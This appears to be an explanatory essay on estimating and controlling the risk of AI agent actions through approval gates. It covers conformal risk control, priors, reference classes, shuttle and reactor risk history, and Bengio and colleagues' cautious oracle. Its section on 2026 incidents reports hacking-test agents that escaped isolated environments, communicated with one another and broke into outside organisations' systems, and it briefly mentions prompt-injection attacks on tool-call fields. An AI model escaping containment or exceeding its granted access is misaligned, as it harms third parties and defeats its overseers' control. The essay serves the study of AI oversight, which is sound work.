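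It is hard to tell whether CORA met its risk target. The paper gives no target for the Phone-Harm results, and the guarantee wouldn't apply to those tasks because they differ by design from the calibration data. In a separate test on 1,075 steps with a target of 5%, 2.42% of steps were harmful. But in a comparison of two versions of the Diagnostician at the same cut-off, the figure for CORA's own version was 5.67%, which is over the target. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possibility is that the Diagnostician let through some actions that the Guardian had rejected, since the guarantee covers only actions that the Guardian's cut-off permits.

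### Harm among the permitted actions

The guarantee limits harmful permitted actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those that the gate escalates. Suppose the target is 1% and the gate permits 40 of every 100 proposed actions. One of those 40 can be harmful, so the rate of harm among permitted actions can be 2.5%. If the gate permits only 10, the rate can reach 10%. The CORA paper incorrectly states that a 1% target keeps harm to 1% of autonomous actions.

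The share of all proposals is still useful for predicting total harm. A 1% target allows an average of 100 harmful actions per 10,000 proposed. But this share is the wrong figure for deciding how far to trust an action that has passed the gate.

The operator can't use the share of permitted actions that are harmful in the same formula, because the proof needs a quantity that never falls as the cut-off rises. That share falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100, for example, if a higher cut-off permits 50 more actions and all of them are harmless. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the quantity can fall, the true risk can be close to its maximum whatever the target. *G-CARB* (2026) avoids this problem in a test on agents' tasks by using, for each cut-off, the highest share found at that cut-off or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to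 methods whose result changes little when one case is added.

Kotte does control the error rate among the outputs that pass, with a stated level of confidence. He also gives a minimum for how much any such method must hold back:

**Share escalated ≥ (overall harm rate − target) / (1 − target).**

If a wave of fraud made 5% of proposed refunds harmful and the company wanted at most 0.4% of the refunds it permitted to be harmful, it would have to escalate at least 4.6% of all proposed refunds. That minimum assumes a perfect risk score, so the company would have to escalate more with a realistic one.

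Another option is to calibrate on harmful cases alone, as *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) does for a system that steers robots with language. This limits the chance that a harmful action gets through, however common such actions are, but it needs many harmful examples. The company has four harmful refunds, so its strictest useful cut-off is just below the lowest of their scores. A fifth harmful refund would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the five. It would therefore have a 1 in 5 chance of scoring lowest, in which case it might pass, so the company couldn't guarantee a miss rate below 20%.

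### An average over different kinds of action

A conformal target also differs from the threshold in the cost formula. With a target of 0.4%, the company would permit all 1,000 refunds to new accounts, including the harmful one that scored 0.90. If the score is a good indicator of risk, that refund was much riskier than average, and under the cost formula it would go to a reviewer. An operator that uses its cost threshold as a conformal target will therefore permit some actions it should escalate.

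The average can hide an even larger problem when it covers different kinds of action. Changes to bank details make up 300 of the company's 20,300 past actions, or about 1.5%. If the company calibrated on all the actions together with a target of 0.1%, and all the harmful actions this allowed were changes to bank details, nearly 7% of those changes could be harmful.

In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, fields that determine where an action goes, such as a payment's recipient, made up about 12% of the fields in the agents' tool calls. A 1% overall target could therefore allow about 8% of these fields to be wrong if all the errors fell in them. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, a gate with an overall target of 10% let through only 2.9% on average but permitted every attacked recipient field.

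They solve this by setting a separate cut-off for each type of field, which requires enough labels for each type. For login credentials, they had between 0 and 22 labels per model, too few for a 1% target. They grouped credentials with other high-risk fields, but the guarantee then covers only the group as a whole. The company would have the same problem with bank details, since 300 labels can support a target no lower than 0.33%, about 83 times the company's limit.

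Separate cut-offs also block a lot of useful work. In tests on six models, no attacks succeeded with separate cut-offs, compared with 6.0% with a single cut-off. But when the gate rejected every flagged call, agents completed 9.9% of tasks, compared with 27.4%. Restoring flagged fields to trusted values where possible raised task completion to 25.2%.

No method can extend the guarantee to each individual action without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) presents this theorem for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown value. When cases vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage for every individual case, whatever the data look like, must produce intervals of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes similar results for weaker goals.

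The same reason applies to a gate. Two refunds are almost never identical in amount, time, customer history and wording, so the record rarely contains a case exactly like the next one. To use the record, the company has to assume that similar refunds carry similar risks. That assumption is usually sensible, but it comes from knowledge of refunds and not from the conformal method.

### Reweighting for changed conditions

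The mix of actions often changes after calibration. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to correct for this when the risk of any given case stays the same and only the frequencies change. Each labelled case receives a weight:

**Weight = how common such cases are now / how common they were in calibration.**

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend this to conformal risk control. The gate adds the weight of the new case to the weights of the harmful permitted cases, then divides by the total weight of all cases, including the new one.

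Suppose a promotion raises the share of refunds that go to new accounts from 5% to 50%. Each labelled refund to a new account then has a weight of 10, and each of the others has a weight of about 0.53. Before reweighting, permitting all 20,000 refunds gives (4 + 1) / 20,001, or about 0.025%. After reweighting, three of the four harmful refunds have a weight of 10, and the result is about 0.20% if the next refund goes to a new account. With a target of 0.1%, the company could have permitted every refund before the promotion but now needs a lower cut-off. Even the lower cut-off may be too high if the promotion attracts fraudsters, because refunds to new accounts would then be riskier than before.

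Reweighting fails completely for cases that never occurred in the calibration data. *JAWS* (2022) formally requires absolute continuity, which means that anything that can happen now must have had some chance of happening in the calibration data. For an app that is missing from the data, the weight is a positive number divided by zero. If the weight of the new case grows without limit, the formula's result approaches 100%. No cut-off then meets the target, so the gate escalates, which is the right response when there is no evidence.

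CORA's weighted version avoids dividing by zero by clipping the weights, or capping them at a maximum. Suppose 1,000 labelled steps come from familiar apps, each with a weight of 1, and at some cut-off the gate would have permitted four harmful ones. If the new app's weight is clipped to 5, the formula gives (4 + 5) / (1,000 + 5), or 0.9%, which meets a 1% target. The gate would start permitting actions in the new app, although none of the labels came from it. CORA acknowledges that the weighted version may not keep the original guarantee.

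A cut-off can still work in unfamiliar conditions. Rahman and colleagues calibrated the cut-off on three sets of tools and tested it on a fourth, and tampering stayed within the 2% target in all 24 combinations of model and tool set. They present this as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

They also give a limit on how far a fixed cut-off can miss its target. If 5% of actions now come from a new app and the rest are unchanged, the overall rate could rise to at most 6% when the target is 1%. For actions in the new app alone, the limit is above 100%, so it gives no information. It also gives no information about the company's first account closure, however many refunds the company has labelled.

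## Why estimates fail for tasks with no track record

The company's agent has never closed an account, so there are no outcomes from which to estimate the risk or calibrate a cut-off. The gate's designers can still have it estimate the risk of the first closure, but they have to use something other than past closures. Some actions that look familiar have the same problem.

### What can be new about an action

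An action can be new even if the agent has done something with the same name thousands of times.

| What is new | Example | What the 20,000 refunds still show |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The agent closes its first account | How often it picks the wrong customer |
| The tool or setting | The company moves to a new payment system | How well the agent judges who is owed money |
| The agent's abilities | A new model can write and run its own programs | Very little about mistakes the old model couldn't make |
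| The scale | 1,000 copies of the agent work at once | The rate of harm when copies work separately |
| An adversary | Fraudsters learn which refunds pass | The rate among customers who aren't trying to beat the gate |

The gate can recognise the first account closure as new because the log contains no earlier one. In the other four cases, the log may still list the action as a refund, so the gate finds 20,000 earlier refunds and uses a risk of 0.02%. The operator therefore has to watch for changes in the agent and its surroundings as well as for unfamiliar actions.

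An agent that is safe on its own can do damage when a thousand copies run at once. If each copy may refund $500 an hour, together they can pay out $500,000 in an hour without any copy exceeding its limit. Fraudsters cause a different problem because they choose their requests after learning what the gate permits. If refunds below $300 pass, they will ask for $290, so the limit itself will raise the share of harmful refunds just below it.

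### When the estimate is only a prior

With no real cases, the beta-binomial estimate depends only on the prior, an imaginary record that the company chooses. Suppose a wrongly closed account would cost $500, so the threshold is 0.4%, as for refunds. Before the agent has closed any accounts, one manager uses the uniform prior, which treats every rate of harm as equally likely. The estimate is 50%, so the gate escalates. Another manager thinks closures are routine and chooses a prior equivalent to 1 harmful case in 1,000, or Beta(1, 999). The estimate is then 0.1%, so the gate permits the closure.

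Assuming complete ignorance doesn't settle the number either. The first manager could treat every tenfold range of rates, from 1 in a million up to 100%, as equally likely, instead of treating every rate as equally likely. A rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would then be as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The average would be about 7% instead of 50%, although both priors are meant to assume nothing.

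Correcting a bad prior can take many real cases. Starting from the uniform prior, the agent would need 248 harmless closures before the estimate fell to 0.4%. With the optimistic prior, the estimate would be 4 / 1,003, or just under 0.4%, even if the first three closures had all caused harm, so the gate would permit a fourth when any sensible manager would have stopped the agent.

The estimate also doesn't show how firmly the manager believes it. A Beta(1, 999) prior and a prior of 0.01 harmful cases in 10 both give 0.1%, but a single harmful closure would raise the first estimate to only 0.2% and the second to about 9%. A gate based only on the starting estimate treats the two priors alike.

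For a new task, the company may not know the threshold any better than it knows the probability of a mistake. If a customer can reopen a closed account in five minutes, a mistake might cost $50, so a $2 review is worth its cost only when the probability of a mistake is above 4%. If the closure destroys records that the customer needs for a legal claim, the loss might be $50,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.004%. An estimate of 0.1% would let the agent act without review in the first case but not in the second.

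### Which past cases resemble the new one

The company could use the rate of harm for similar actions instead of inventing a prior. Suppose it has records for two kinds of action that include account closures.

| Past actions | Cases | Harmful | Rate | Verdict at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to customer records | 50,000 | 5 | 0.01% | Permit |
| Irreversible deletions | 200 | 6 | 3% | Escalate |

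A closure edits a customer's record and also deletes things the company can't restore. The rate for deletions is 300 times the rate for edits, and nothing in the track record of either determines which rate applies to closures.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises because an event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Many people see it as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a rate within a group of cases. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it also affect the other main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief.

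The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Here that would be the deletions, if 200 cases are enough. But if most of those deletions removed duplicate files, they are little help in estimating the risk when a customer wants to leave. The company needs statistics on closures by this agent, which has not performed any.

Doctors have the same problem when they apply the results of a trial to one patient. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed treating probabilities for an individual patient as credences, or degrees of belief. Devanesan (2023) replies in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this does not solve the problem, because the doctor must still decide which objective considerations should count. The manager who chose Beta(1, 999) also had to make that decision. Calling closures "routine" put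 them in the same class as record edits, but the formula does not show that choice.

### Failures that nobody listed

The company could instead list the ways a closure can go wrong, estimate the probability of each and add them up. Engineers use this method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), for reactors and spacecraft. For a closure, the list might include picking the wrong customer and obeying an impostor.

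If a failure isn't on the list, it adds nothing to the total risk estimate, as if its probability were zero. Suppose that when one person's account is closed, an old piece of software also stops payments to other members of their family. If nobody on the risk team knows about that software, the total will be too low however carefully they estimate everything else.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, distinguish risks nobody knew about from risks people knew about but underestimated. They write that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) usually works well for combinations of component failures that follow from the system's design, but badly when parts affect each other in ways the designers never intended. Tests of separate parts tend to miss these interactions. Tests of the whole system in real conditions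 could reveal them, but for a spacecraft they cost too much to repeat often enough to demonstrate a low risk.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction between these situations in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the probability by reasoning, as with dice, or from many similar cases, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where the event can't validly be grouped with others, so any number is only an opinion. In Knight's terms, the company's refunds involve risk, and its first account closure involves uncertainty. Changes of bank details fall in between, because the company has 300 cases but needs tens of thousands.

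Bayesian statisticians reply that a person can always give a probability. One way to find the manager's is to offer her a choice between two bets. One pays $100 if the closure causes harm, and the other pays $100 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 1,000 balls. If she has no preference when five of the balls are red, her probability of harm is 0.5%.

The Bayesian would also reply to a manager who refuses to give a number that the gate must still either permit the closure or escalate it. A company that permits it and wants to minimise its costs is acting as though the probability were 0.4% or less, even if nobody wrote down a figure.

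That argument is a good reason to state a probability, but a threshold requires more than willingness to bet. Suppose a colleague takes the same test and stops at three red balls. His probability is 0.3%, so the gate would permit the closure on his figure and escalate it on hers. No past closure can show whose figure is more accurate. The Bayesian rules require only that each person's probabilities fit together, so that the chances of harm and no harm add up to 100%. Checking whether the probabilities match what happens takes many cases.

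An opinion is good enough when every reasonable opinion leads to the same verdict. If a closure could lose at most $1, a review costing $2 would never be worthwhile, and the gate could permit every closure. If a closure could lose $50 million, someone who has never seen a closure could not reasonably be confident enough to meet the threshold of 1 in 25 million. Between these extremes, the verdict depends on whose opinion the gate uses, unless a cautious bound that allows for several explanations gives a clear answer.

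### The space shuttle

Engineers have often had to estimate a system's risk before it had a track record, and in some cases the estimate can be compared with what happened later. NASA's space shuttles first flew in 1981. Two of their 135 flights killed the entire crew, when Challenger broke up in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger, the physicist Feynman found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The table adds the formal studies that Benjamin and colleagues list.

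| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, by engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of data | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA, 1995, limited study | 1 in 131 |
| NASA, 1998, limited study | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, 2003 to 2010, full studies | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
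| *Actual losses, 2 in 135 flights* | *About 1 in 68* |

With only two losses in 135 flights, the exact 95% interval for the loss rate per flight is wide, from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. The record is still enough to reject the managers' figure, because if that figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The engineers' figure and Weatherwax's are both within the interval.

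The shuttle's early flights were more dangerous than its 30-year average suggests. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model and three decades of experience to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. Benjamin and colleagues give the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. The space news site collectSPACE gives NASA's figures as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. These are also model estimates, and analysts who know how two shuttles were lost may give those causes too much weight.

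The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have justified an estimate close to the managers' figure. By the exact form of the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk was about 12% per flight, or 1 in 9. Even with a true risk of 1 in 12, there was roughly a 12% chance that all 24 flights would succeed. Hamlin found that the shuttle became hardly any safer during its first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes of the risk.

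Managers misread some warnings as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets a third of the way through their radius. In a test, a seal failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep.

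The argument about the boosters was partly about which rockets to use as the reference class. Solid-fuel rockets had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets were uncrewed and that a crewed vehicle was different. The more careful inspection of crewed flights justified adjusting the rate for ordinary rockets, but NASA's crewed record was too short to support a figure hundreds of times lower.

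Feynman also found a way to allow for failures that nobody had thought of. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A flight runs each engine for about 500 seconds, so his guess implies a 1 in 500 chance per engine per flight, before adding known problems. NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000 for the engines. Feynman's method works without a list of possible failures but requires a record of past surprises, and the company has none for account closures.

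NASA had largely avoided formal risk analysis, so it would be unfair to blame the method for the managers' figure. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that this resistance contributed to the accident, and quotes a former NASA head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

### Early nuclear risk studies

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Benjamin and colleagues call the first modern, full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, estimated that an American reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three accidents with core melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

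Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that analysts had already recognised. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the study had left out of its calculation. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. Counting Fukushima alone gives about 1 in 15,000, close to the study's prediction. On this reading, the study estimated the risks on its list fairly well but missed about two-thirds of the total risk.

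The comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only three accidents. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more. The study also covered American reactors, while Chernobyl's had a very different Soviet design. The observed rate also depends on how accidents are counted. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident but note that three cores melted. Counting each melt separately would make the observed rate about 1 in 3,000.

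The first two accidents reportedly happened within 4,000 reactor-years, which is ten times the predicted rate. But choosing a period because it contains two accidents makes the rate look high. Four times the predicted rate is the safer estimate, although the early risk may well have been higher.

### Estimation from known parts

The Reactor Safety Study had no record of core melts in commercial reactors to count, but it added up the risks of known parts and was off by a factor of four. That error was much smaller than the error of the shuttle managers at NASA, who relied on confident judgement. Weatherwax's estimate for the shuttle was also within about a factor of three of the later figure for the first flight. These results are good evidence that estimates for new systems can be useful.

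Benjamin and colleagues calculated the ratio between the early risk of several systems and the part of that risk that came from known causes. A ratio of 1 means that analysts who knew those causes would have missed nothing important.

| System | Total early risk ÷ risk from known causes |
|---|---|
| Delta rocket | About 1 |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 |
| US Army equipment | About 3 |
| Space shuttle, before its 25th flight | About 5 |
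| Hydro-mechanical devices | About 6 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 |

The ratios are rough estimates. Nobody did a probabilistic risk assessment for the early rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues worked backwards from the rockets' failures. For the Army equipment and the hydro-mechanical devices, they assumed that better technology accounted for a factor of two of the later improvement.

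Delta did best because little about it was new. Its engineers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the components that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, and those failures had already revealed most of the unexpected problems. Soviet engineers developed Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure, and Benjamin and colleagues suggest this is why the ratio was so high.

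Feynman pointed out that engineers normally test an engine's materials first, then components such as bearings, and finally the whole engine, so they understand how each part fails before they combine the parts. NASA designed and assembled the shuttle's main engine all at once. When a turbine blade cracked, it was hard to tell whether the cause was the metal, the heat or the vibration, and testing complete engines to find out was very expensive.

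The company can try the same approach with account closures. Suppose its refund record shows that the agent picks the wrong customer in 1 of 5,000 actions, and records from human staff show that 1 in 2,500 closure requests comes from an impostor. If the agent would obey every impostor, the two risks add up to 0.06%, which is below the threshold of 0.4%. Multiplying that total by five to allow for missing risks gives 0.3%, which is still below the threshold, but multiplying it by ten gives 0.6%, which is above it.

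None of the ratios in the table comes from a software agent, so the company has no good reason to choose five over ten. Closures resemble Delta if the agent uses familiar tools to do something that staff have done for years. They are more like the shuttle if they trigger changes in several other systems that nobody has tested together. The company should also check that the borrowed rates still apply, because an impostor who knows that an agent now handles closures may try much more often.

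An operator could estimate the risk of a new task from how often agents went wrong in their first few attempts at other new tasks. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely use the history of other rockets to estimate the risk of a new rocket's first flights. They do this because a probabilistic risk assessment usually describes a mature rocket, after testing and flights have removed many early causes of failure. In the data that Benjamin and colleagues collected, 21 of 75 early launches (28%) failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Applying this method to agents would require results from dozens of new tasks, so a company that has added only three would not have enough data.

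### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented. The agents were trying to get the answers to their test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

OpenAI had published a risk rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. It rated the model's hacking ability as High, one level below Critical, the top of its scale. In tests, the model found weaknesses and parts of attacks but could not complete an attack on a well-defended system by itself. OpenAI added at the time that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

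The incident doesn't prove that this rating was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use did most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it applies to released models, to measure the models' full abilities. The rating described what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on its own in particular tests, not how likely several models without those safeguards were to leave their environment.

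OpenAI isolated its agents to keep them off the internet, so it had considered that they might reach it. It had not expected agents with separate tasks to find ways of communicating and share their discoveries. OpenAI writes that this took their abilities well beyond what any single agent might have achieved. Even an accurate estimate based on one agent would have missed that. The framework behind the ratings covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

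The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898 (22%), that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have no known solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches. A record of their behaviour on tasks they could solve would therefore have been a poor guide to their behaviour on tasks they could not.

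OpenAI had some evidence before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security investigation on July 5, made repairs and resumed testing. The leaders of that investigation didn't know how significant the earlier communication was.

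This resembles the eroded seals on the shuttle. There too, people saw a system behave in an unplanned way and continued when no disaster followed. The important warning is easier to recognise afterwards, and a company that tests agents for hacking ability probably gets many alerts that lead to nothing. But when an agent reaches the internet from an environment meant to prevent it, an assumption behind the risk estimate has been disproved. OpenAI could have treated the estimate as invalid at that point, without knowing what the agents would do next.

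OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a count of three incidents involving six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 run in 23,500.

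Anthropic could not use the overall rate of 1 in 23,500 runs as the risk of the next test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake in another firm's test environment. The rate must have been higher among runs with that mistake, and it may have been much lower among properly isolated runs. Four of the six runs in which models reached the internet affected the same organisation, so the six were not independent.

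In another case that Anthropic describes, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given the model internet access. A risk analysis that listed only escapes from isolated environments would have missed this case.

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, about three months before the attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic didn't find it until it searched the logs in July. Until then, anyone counting known cases at Anthropic would have found none in more than 100,000 runs, even though at least one had already happened. By the rule of three, they would have put the upper limit on the incident rate at about 1 in 33,000 or lower.

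## Bounding the risk when several explanations fit the evidence

The gate could keep several explanations of how account closures work and permit the first closure only if the probability of harm is below the threshold under every plausible explanation. The managers who disagree about that closure would then not have to agree on a single probability.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024; peer-reviewed version 2025) worked out when such a rule limits the true probability of harm. They assume that one of the candidate theories of the world is right, but nobody knows which. A vote among the theories could go against the right one. The highest estimate of harm from any theory can't be lower than the right theory's estimate, but relying on it would let one far-fetched theory block every action. The method therefore takes the highest estimate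 only among theories that fit the evidence reasonably well.

### Letting the most pessimistic plausible theory decide

A theory in this sense gives a probability for everything the gate might observe and for the harm that each action might cause. The gate starts by giving every theory a prior weight. After each observation it updates the weights:

**New weight = old weight × the probability the theory gave to what happened, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.**

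Suppose the company moves to a new payment system and the agent proposes its first refund there, for $200. A review costs $2, so the risk threshold is 1%. The company has three theories about the new system. In A, it works like the old one. In B, it sometimes pays the wrong person. In C, it usually pays the wrong person.

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
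| A | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 0.09 | 2% | 0.18% |
| C | 0.01 | 60% | 0.60% |
| *Average* | | | *0.87%* |

A gate that uses the average permits the refund, because 0.87% is below 1%. The cautious rule first ranks the theories by weight and counts a theory as plausible if

**its weight ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all theories ranked above it).**

The caution setting α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more theories. The gate uses the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories. At α = 0.05, theory B must have a weight of at least 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.05, to count as plausible, and its weight is 0.09. The gate excludes theory C because its weight is only 0.01, and it also needs 0.05.

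| α | Plausible theories | Probability of harm used | Verdict at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.1% | Permit |
| 0.05 | A and B | 2% | Block |
| 0.01 | A, B and C | 60% | Block |

The cautious rule can be less strict than the average. If theory A had a weight of 0.98 and theory C had 0.02, the average would be about 1.3% and the gate would block the refund. At α = 0.05, the cautious rule would drop theory C, use theory A's estimate of 0.1% and permit the refund. An operator worried about unlikely disasters could apply both rules and block any action that fails either.

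### What the guarantee requires

Bengio and colleagues prove one result for independent data and another for data whose pattern can change.

For independent data, the gate picks the theory with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. In the example this is theory C, so the gate would use 60%. Once the gate has seen enough data,

**true probability of harm ≤ probability of harm under the theory with the largest product.**

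The proof relies on the true theory having the largest weight once there is enough data. Another theory can then have a larger product of weight and probability of harm only if its probability of harm is higher, which makes the estimate too cautious.

The result assumes that the observations are independent and come from a source that never changes. It also assumes that the theories form a finite or infinite list, that no two predict the same observations, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. Even under these assumptions, the result doesn't specify how much data is enough, so an operator can't tell whether the limit already applies.

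Fraudsters adapt and agents change, so the second result is more useful. It covers the rule with α:

**If α < δ × the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories.**

Here δ (delta) is the chance that the guarantee fails, for example 5%. The observations no longer have to be independent, and two theories may predict the same observations. The limit holds for every action at every moment, not just after a long record. But the true theory must still be on the list with a prior weight above zero, and the gate must calculate the weights exactly. Every theory must also assign a probability to harm, which is defined as an event that either happens or doesn't. Developers don't have to list every forbidden outcome, but they do have to supply data about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave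 the question of how to do that for later work.

The proof depends on how far misleading observations can reduce the true theory's weight. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1/3, then 1 divided by its weight starts at 3. Bengio and colleagues show that this quantity doesn't rise on average as observations arrive. A quantity that is never negative and doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So the true theory's weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 1/60, or about 0.017. If α is smaller than that, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory stays plausible and the gate takes its probability of harm into account.

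In the refund example, suppose each of the three theories has a prior weight of 1/3. For 95% confidence, α must be below about 0.017. An α of 0.016 leaves out theory C, so the limit on the probability of harm is 2%. For 97% confidence, α must be below 0.01, which includes theory C again and raises the limit to 60%. The earlier setting of 0.05 supports less than 85% confidence. It can't support 95% confidence with any prior, because the true theory's prior weight would have to be above 1.

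Since the operator doesn't know which theory is true, it has to choose α for the least likely theory that it wants the guarantee to cover. Bengio and colleagues also give a limit that is easier to compute, the largest product divided by both δ and the true theory's prior weight. With prior weights of 1/3 and 95% confidence, this is 0.6% / (0.05 × 1/3), or 36%. If the true theory's prior weight were 1%, the limit would be 1,200%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

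### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, a standard problem called a bandit. Each arm had ten features, each present or absent. A hidden pattern determined which features paid, and random noise changed the payout slightly each time. The machine exploded and ended the game if any payout exceeded a fixed level, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. The agent played up to 25 rounds and favoured the arms with the highest estimated payouts.

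The gate started with equal weights on all 1,024 possible hidden patterns. Over 10,000 games, Bengio and colleagues compared the two cautious rules with a gate that used the average and one that was given the true pattern.

With α close to 0, the gate rejected almost every action. Few games ended in an explosion, but the agent earned very little, even when the threshold was fairly high. With α close to 1, the gate rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Values in between gave results similar to the plain average, sometimes with more explosions and lower earnings. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions didn't hold here, was about as restrictive as the other rule with a small α.

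At large α, the gate usually underestimated the probability of harm for actions whose true probability was 50%, where underestimates matter most. Overall, it still overestimated the probability more often than the theory guarantees, but most of those overestimates were for safer actions. An operator who checked only the overall rate of overestimates would therefore miss the problem.

Even the gate that was given the true pattern allowed many explosions at a 10% threshold, because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

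In the simulation, each pattern starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so α must be below about 1 in 20,000 for 95% confidence. With 30 unknown features instead of ten, α would have to be below about 1 in 21 billion.

That is less restrictive than it sounds if the data can distinguish between the theories. If each observation is twice as likely under the true theory as under a particular wrong one, the wrong theory's weight relative to the true theory's halves with each observation. About 15 observations are then enough to rule out the wrong theory at the first setting, and about 35 at the second. But no amount of data rules out a theory that predicts the same observations as the true one.

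### Theories that disagree only about the new action

Before an agent closes its first customer account, several theories about the risk can fit the evidence. Suppose the company has two. In the first, closures are like edits to customer records, and 0.01% of closures cause harm. In the second, 10% of closures also stop payments to a relative because of old software. Both theories make the same predictions about refunds, so each refund multiplies their weights by the same number. If the weights start at 99% and 1%, they are still 99% and 1% after 20,000 refunds. With no closures on record, the company's verdict on the first one depends on the prior weights.

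The average probability of harm is 0.11%, which is below the company's threshold of 0.4%, so a gate that uses the average permits the closure. At α = 0.05, the cautious rule excludes the second theory and also permits the closure. At α = 0.005, the rule includes the second theory, uses that theory's 10% probability of harm, and escalates.

The guarantee still holds for the first closure, because it covers every action. But α must be below 0.0005 to cover the second theory at 95% confidence, and the gate then escalates. Escalating is sensible here, but people can invent a disaster theory for almost any new action. If the gate gives weight to all of these theories, it will escalate nearly every new action, which a much simpler rule could do.

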